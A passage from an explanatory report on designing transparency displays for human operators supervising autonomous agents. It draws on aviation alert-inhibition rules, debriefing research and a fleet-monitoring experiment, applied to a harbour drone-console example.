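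Operators could instead approve the rule before the shift, when they have time to think. The harbour operator might let the console hide fuel and speed when more than three alarms are open, but never the sensors a plan depends on. Johnson suggests that operators might accept the changes more readily if they helped set the triggers. The changes would also be easier to predict, though someone who wrote the rule during a quiet watch may misjudge what they will need in an emergency.

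### Keeping changes predictable

Designers can give each kind of information its own place and leave that place empty when the display hides the information. This uses more of the screen than moving the other lines up, but the operator never has to search for a line that has moved. A short label in the space, such as "Reasons hidden: high workload", shows what is hidden and why, and gives the operator something to click.

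A display switches back and forth less often if it has separate thresholds for removing and restoring detail. Suppose the console measures the operator's workload every ten seconds while the true workload stays at 70, and the readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. With a single threshold at 70, each reading has an even chance of changing the display, so changes come about every 20 seconds on average. If the console instead hides detail only when a reading is at least two standard deviations of the error above 70, and restores it only when a reading is at least two below, each reading has about a 2.3 per cent chance of causing the next change. Changes then come about seven minutes apart on average.

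The gap between the thresholds also has to allow for the display's effect on workload. If reading the agent's reasons adds eight points to the operator's workload and the gap is only five points, the console could repeatedly hide the reasons, detect the drop, restore them and detect the rise, even with perfect measurements. A gap of at least eight points prevents this loop. But a wide gap delays the return of useful detail, and two operators with the same workload may see different displays because one was busier a few minutes earlier.

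A minimum display time limits how often the console can change, whatever the readings. If every display had to stay for 30 seconds, the console could change at most twice a minute. But if the console hid the agent's reasoning just before recommending Plan A, the operator could be without that reasoning for half of the minute available for the decision. A designer could apply the minimum only to detail already on the screen and let the console restore hidden detail immediately.

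A manual override lets the operator correct the console's choice. It has to last long enough to be useful, because opening the reasoning helps little if the next high reading closes it again. On the harbour console, the override could stay in force until the operator accepts or rejects the plan.

Adaptive automation provides most of the available evidence for these measures, as the table shows.

| Measure | Evidence from transparency displays | Evidence from adaptive automation |
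|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions | No test with a display that adapts its transparency | Hancock found that moving an automated task's display helped one task and made no difference to another |
| Labels that explain a change | Roth and colleagues found benefits from explaining an agent's changing help, but did not test labels for hidden detail | Johnson recommends showing the current mode and preferably the reason for it |
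| Separate thresholds | No test | Vogl and colleagues used two thresholds to trigger handoffs, but did not compare them with a single one |
| Minimum display time | No test | No test in the experiments described here |
| Manual override | Experiments let people open detail, but not overrule a display that adapted by itself | Johnson associates rapid override with healthier trust |

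## What should be shown in each phase of a task?

Changing the display with the phase of the task avoids many of the problems of changing it with an estimate of the operator's workload. The operator already knows that a patrol has started or that an interception is under way, so a different screen does not surprise them. Designers can decide in advance what to show in each phase, and instructors can teach it. The console also needs no sensor on the operator and cannot misclassify careful reading as overload.

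The phase is only a rough guide to what an operator needs on a given night, because two interceptions can differ more from each other than either does from a quiet patrol. The console also has to identify which phase the task is in. A take-off has a clear beginning, but an interception at the harbour might begin with the sentry's report, the agent's recommendation or the operator's approval. Vogl and colleagues advised Army designers to show reasoning in selected phases but did not test this, so a designer has to work out what to show in each phase from other evidence.

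### What the operator has to decide

The most useful starting point is the decision the operator still has to make and the time left to make it.

| Phase | What the operator decides | Time available | Most useful SAT levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | When to rely on the agent | Hours or days | 2, with the agent's limits and error rates from 3 |
| Planning | Which plans and limits to approve | Minutes or hours | 1, 2 and 3 |
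| Routine execution | Whether anything needs attention | Seconds for each glance | 1, with the next expected event from 3 |
| Abnormal event | Whether to accept the agent's response | About a minute at the harbour | 1 and 3, with any reason from 2 that the operator may know to be wrong |
| Transfer of control | What to do first | Seconds | 1, with the most urgent projection from 3 |
| Review | What to change next time | Hours | 2, with the projections from 3 set against what happened |

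The last column is a judgement. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) concluded that it was too early to treat the SAT model as a validated framework for design. Similar content appeared at different levels in different displays built on the model, and the experiments gave inconsistent results. The levels are convenient labels for content, but designers can't use them to work out what will be effective.

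### Explaining before and after the mission

Christopher Miller, who compared automation to a subordinate with delegated authority, has also proposed displaced transparency, which means giving much of the explanation before or after the mission. People often use automation because they are busy, so the moment when it acts is a bad time to make them read an explanation. In deep space or under radio jamming, the explanation may not reach them at all. Human supervisors handle the same problem with distant subordinates by training and planning beforehand and debriefing afterwards.

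His example is a reconnaissance flight in which an uncrewed aircraft has little to explain as long as things go as planned. The supervisor and the aircraft agree that it will fly to the search area for an hour and then search for an hour. It will then watch a target for another hour if it has found one, and leave if it has not. Forty-five minutes into the flight, the supervisor knows without any message that the aircraft is on its way (level 1), that it is going there to search (level 2) and that the search should start in 15 minutes (level 3). If the aircraft later reports only that it is monitoring, the supervisor can infer that it has found a target.

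Miller reasons that people need an explanation where their understanding of a situation differs from the agent's. Planning removes many of these differences in advance, and a debriefing removes others before the next mission. However, Miller acknowledges that people may not ask for an explanation when they wrongly assume they agree with the agent, as the harbour operator might with Plan A.

The evidence for this proposal is indirect because it comes from debriefs among people. Miller cites Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis, which covered 2,136 people in 46 samples and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent on average. A software agent can replay its decisions more exactly than a person can, but it may be much worse at answering questions such as "what would have changed your mind?"

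*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to the design of a US Air Force system that helps operators stop small hostile drones. The design divides explanation among training, a briefing before the mission, the mission and a review. The operator can adjust the amount of detail in each phase.

One part of the design covers the actions an operator may take against a drone. Level 1 lists the permitted and forbidden actions, level 2 gives the rule of engagement behind each, and level 3 predicts how the permissions will change as the drone moves. The existing system can also act against a drone by itself under certain conditions, which can confuse operators who don't know the conditions. An instructor can explain them in a classroom, but an operator who first sees an automatic action during an attack has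 no time to work out why it happened.

Barber and colleagues also propose an experiment with six groups. One would get transparency in all four phases, another would get it in none, and each of the other four would miss it in a single phase. The group that missed it only during the mission, when operators are busy, would still get everything Miller recommends. If that group did as well as the group that had transparency in every phase, the display during the mission would be adding little.

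Barber and colleagues report no results. Their design has no group that gets transparency only during the mission, which is how most earlier experiments presented it, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining before the mission works better than explaining during it. They also point out that some task information has to stay on the screen because nobody could do the job without it.

### Events nobody planned for

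The main difficulty with Miller's proposal is that a briefing covers only what people thought of beforehand. But he argues that a shared plan helps even when something unexpected happens. If the reconnaissance aircraft develops a fuel leak while watching a target, the supervisor already knows roughly where it is and how far it has to fly home, so needs only a report of the leak to see that the aircraft will have to stop watching.

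This works when the event disrupts a plan that the supervisor already knows. But at the harbour, the agent puts Plan A together only after the sentry reports the unlit boat. A briefing can cover the facts behind the plan, such as which drones are suitable at night, but the operator first sees the plan itself with a minute to go. Van de Merwe's findings are another reason for caution, because displaying the system's reasoning protected navigators' comprehension in complex traffic.

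A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the share of surprises. Suppose the operator remembers a relevant fact from the briefing 70 per cent of the time, but reads and uses the same fact on a crowded screen only 40 per cent of the time. If u is the share of relevant facts that arise after the briefing, the chance that the operator uses the fact is

briefing alone: 0.7 × (1 − u)

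screen alone: 0.4

The briefing works more often than the screen as long as u is below about 43 per cent. If one fact in five arises after the briefing, the briefing alone works 56 per cent of the time and the screen alone 40 per cent. Using both raises the figure to about 74 per cent, provided that forgetting the briefing doesn't make the operator more likely to miss the line on the screen. It is therefore better to use both than to choose one, although the screen takes up time that the briefing does not.

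Miller predicted that explaining at other times would improve situation awareness and reduce workload, even in unanticipated situations, but had not tested this. A fair test would have to include events that the briefing did not cover.

### How airliners hold back alerts

Aviation has long changed what people see and hear by phase of flight. During a take-off, the crew can normally stop on the runway until the aircraft reaches a speed called V1. Beyond V1, it is usually safer to continue the take-off, even with a fault.

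The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airliners to sound a warning early in the take-off roll if, for example, the wing flaps are in the wrong position. The warning must continue until the crew corrects the setting, abandons the take-off, raises the nose to lift off or switches the warning off.

Late in the roll, the same warning can do harm. The FAA's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems* (1993) lets manufacturers suppress it at high speed where this is safe. The warning basically means stop, without identifying which part is wrong. If vibration made a sensor fail and trigger the warning, the crew might brake hard at a speed where braking could cause an accident. The guidance notes that a warning at that point may be more hazardous than relying on the crew's skill and training. The flaps still matter just as much as before, but the crew can no longer make the decision the warning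 was meant to support.

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) gives more general advice on meeting a binding rule against presenting inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. It recommends holding back an alert if the crew could cause a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it, if they don't need the information, or if one higher-level alert can replace several with the same cause. The manufacturer should document analyses and tests showing that the delay or omission does not reduce safety. In Europe, EASA's standard for all-weather operations, *CS AWO.C.TOO.108 Alerts* (2022), requires that alerts do not distract the pilot making the take-off.

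The FAA's advice on inhibiting alerts consists of these tests and does not list alerts that must never be inhibited. It distinguishes preventing an alert from silencing one that has started. However, US rules and guidance do protect some alerts.

| Alert | Protection |
|---|---|
| Unsafe take-off configuration | Must sound early in the roll. To leave out one source of the warning for the whole roll, the manufacturer needs the FAA to accept that the aircraft is equally safe without it |
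| Stall | The tone should repeat until the danger ends, and the crew should not be able to cancel it unless it interferes with their response |
| Terrain ahead | The voice warning should repeat until the danger ends, and the crew should not be able to cancel it unless it interferes with their response |
| Engine fire | The bell should repeat, but the crew can cancel it once they have acknowledged the fire |

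Aircraft with similar jobs can treat the same event differently. If an engine catches fire on an Airbus A320 just after V1, the crew sees a red message and flashing warning lights and hears a repeating chime. NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues* lists no inhibit for any of these. On the Boeing 717, a boxed red message appears, but the fire bell and main warning lights stay off until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or has been in flight for 25 seconds, whichever comes first. The 717's designers separated the information from the part of the alert that grabs attention. The harbour console could likewise silence the chime for a ground vehicle's low battery during an interception but keep the words on the screen.

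Suppressing messages can also hide a fact that the crew could use. On the A320, a fire can burn through both heat detectors in an engine, and the fire warning may then go out briefly as if the fire had stopped. Messages about the failed detectors appear only after the aircraft climbs through 1,500 feet. In most take-offs, a detector fault is a distraction that can wait. During a fire, knowing about it would give the crew reason to doubt that the fire was out, just as knowing about the failed camera gives the harbour operator reason to doubt Plan A. According to NASA, the fire warning comes back about five seconds after the detectors fail, a safeguard that the harbour console lacks.

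Operators can misuse the ability to suppress alerts. Some pilots switch off terrain alerts in advance because the alerts become a nuisance when they deliberately fly low. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports an FAA warning that this can end in a crash into the ground, especially if the weather worsens and the pilots lose track of where they are. The FAA's 2010 guidance calls for a clear and unmistakable indication for as long as the crew is inhibiting an alert. On the harbour console, an operator who hid the agent's reasoning during a patrol would need the same reminder that it was hidden when the interception began.

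Aircraft alerting is a limited model for agent displays because it relies on what pilots already know. An alert can be as short as "pull up" because the pilot has learned what it means and what to do. Most of the explanation took place in training, as Miller recommends. The FAA notes that checklists, training or basic airmanship normally define the crew's response. The harbour agent, however, produces new plans, and no existing checklist covers the reasons for them.

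### Watching a fleet when little goes wrong

During routine execution, the operator mostly decides whether to intervene. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied this decision with 24 people who each monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated road vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. Participants had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and hand it to another operator. Each vehicle had a video feed, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, a text message giving the reason for the stop, and a coloured border.

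The border turned amber when a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. Amber meant that the vehicle was expected to move again, for example after waiting at traffic lights. Bogg and Birrell thought the change would make it easier for people to notice vehicles that needed help. To test this, they left the colour unchanged in the last event for one vehicle in each trial. The vehicle needed help in half of these events.

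People intervened more often without the amber border, both when the vehicle needed help (p = .004) and when it did not (p = .002). The alert therefore reassured people, which prevented needless interventions but also seems to have led them not to help some stuck vehicles.

The altered events always came at the end of a trial, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the result. Participants had also learned to expect the colour change. A border that stayed green, which meant the vehicle was moving, would have contradicted the timer and the video and given them good reason to intervene. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a status mark fails than of how a console designed without one would perform.

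The text messages were more strongly associated with what people did. When a vehicle asked for help, participants provided it 92 per cent of the time, and when it did not ask, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. Responding only to requests is efficient if the vehicle can detect that it is stuck. But some of the vehicles that needed help had stopped without giving a reason, and an operator who waits for a request will miss those.

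The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (r = .83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54 per cent of all needless interventions. Participants knew why the vehicle had stopped but could not tell how the boarding was going, and several asked for updates or a camera inside the vehicle. In SAT terms, they had levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. A message such as "passenger boarding, about 20 seconds left" might have kept them from intervening, but the experiment did not test this.

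Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. The operator would then have to treat silence as a warning, but a lost radio link also produces silence. A message such as "not sure why I have stopped" would avoid that confusion and would be easy to compare with silence in the same simulator.

### Automation that runs unseen

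Some automation may need no display during a mission. Skraaning and colleagues, writing for the US nuclear industry, distinguish two meanings of transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency, the meaning used for the harbour console, is showing the operator what the automation is doing. "Seeing-through" transparency is making the automation so unobtrusive that the operator seems to work directly on the task.

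Their example of the second kind is electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid by itself. A driver who had to read about each correction would be worse off. In a nuclear control room, automation that works reliably in the background could likewise free the crew to watch the plant. The crews did worse when separate displays showed them a start-up agent's activity, which lends this some support.

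The same paper uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed that the software was fail-safe and would never need the pilots' help. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see or understand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' transition training. It had once considered a light to show that the system had failed.

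Boeing hid MCAS from pilots during flight and, in a separate decision, left it out of their training. Miller's argument supports removing an explanation from a busy phase only if people get it in another phase. Despite the MCAS accidents, Skraaning and colleagues do not reject unseen automation. They suggest that MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors and been changed in other ways.

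A designer could therefore let a function run unseen if the operator has no decision to make about it and learned about it in training, and if its failure produces an alert. The FAA's 1993 guidance applies the last condition to the take-off warning, which should alert the crew immediately if it stops working. At the harbour, the software that holds Boat 2 on course against the tide could run unseen, but the operator has to see the agent's choice of drone in order to approve it.

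### Taking over in seconds

When an operator has to take control, an explanation that begins at the same time as the request will probably come too late. Drivers in Taylor's study responded in about two seconds on average, but a ten-word reason spoken at three words a second takes more than three seconds.

The explanation can come earlier if the system can predict the problem. A car approaching known roadworks could explain the handover half a minute ahead, then request it in three words. Explaining in advance also gives the driver a chance to object. An explanation afterwards comes too late for that, but it can help the driver understand the next handover, and it does not compete with steering for the driver's attention.

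For an emergency nobody foresaw, aircraft practice suggests showing the operator what to do before explaining why. The FAA's guidance calls for a dedicated voice message or sound, with matching words or symbols in front of each pilot, so that neither has to consult another display. If Boat 2 lost its way among moored ships, the harbour console could give the instruction "steer Boat 2, ship ahead" and leave the reason for the failure until the boat was clear. It is reasonable to infer this order from aircraft alerts, but pilots receive those alerts about an aircraft they are already flying. The harbour operator may not have looked at Boat 2 for ten minutes and would also need its position and speed.

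### One night at the harbour, phase by phase

The table applies these arguments to the harbour console. (E) marks contents that rest at least partly on an experiment, and (J) marks contents that rest on judgement, including judgement based on aviation practice.

| Phase | Default display | Detail on request | Events that override the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How the agent chooses plans (J); practice with some wrong recommendations (E) | The full calculation behind any plan (J) | A software update that changes how the agent plans brings the operator back for training (J) |
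| Planning, at the start of the shift | Reasons and projections for each likely plan (E); the equipment each plan depends on (J) | Fuel and speed figures (J) | A reported fault brings up every plan it affects (J) |
| Routine patrol | A mark for stops that the agent expects (E); time stationary and time until the vehicle should move (J) | Why each vehicle has its route (J) | A vehicle leaves its route, stops for too long or loses contact (J) |
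| Interception | The plan and its main reason (E); the sensor it depends on and the arrival time (J) | The other reasons and a comparison with Plan B (J) | A collision risk or the loss of a vehicle appears at once, and the operator cannot hide it (J) |
| Transfer of control | The action needed, then the vehicle's position and speed (J) | Its recent track (J) | If the handover is predictable, the reason comes before the request (J) |
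| Review, next morning | What the agent recommended, why, and what happened (J) | The complete log (J) | A wrong plan or near miss brings up what the agent did not know (J) |

The experiments behind the (E) entries did not vary the display by phase. The life-support experiments support practice with wrong recommendations, Mercado's experiment supports showing reasons and projections, and the convoy experiment supports stating the main reason briefly. Bogg and Birrell's result supports marking expected stops only where needless interventions are the bigger problem, because the mark may also hide real problems. Every entry in the last two columns is a judgement.

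The console needs a rule for when to change displays between phases. It could switch to the interception display when the operator opens the sentry's report, so the screen never changes while the operator is reading something else. It could switch back only when the operator confirms that the boats have finished, because the agent might treat the interception as over while the operator is still dealing with it.

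In the example of the unlit boat, the planning screen would help most, by listing Drone 1's thermal camera under every night plan while the technician is still in the room. The technician points out that the camera has failed, the operator marks it as unavailable, and the agent stops offering plans that need it. When the sentry calls, the agent recommends Drone 2, and the operator can approve the plan without having to remember that Drone 1's camera has failed.

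If the technician mentions the fault an hour later, the planning screen has already gone. The words "needs thermal camera" on the interception screen give the operator one more chance to make the connection, but there is a lot else to read in that minute. If the camera fails at midnight and nobody notices, neither screen helps, because nobody at the harbour knows anything that contradicts the agent. The drone would need to test its camera before take-off and report a failure through an alert shown in every phase.
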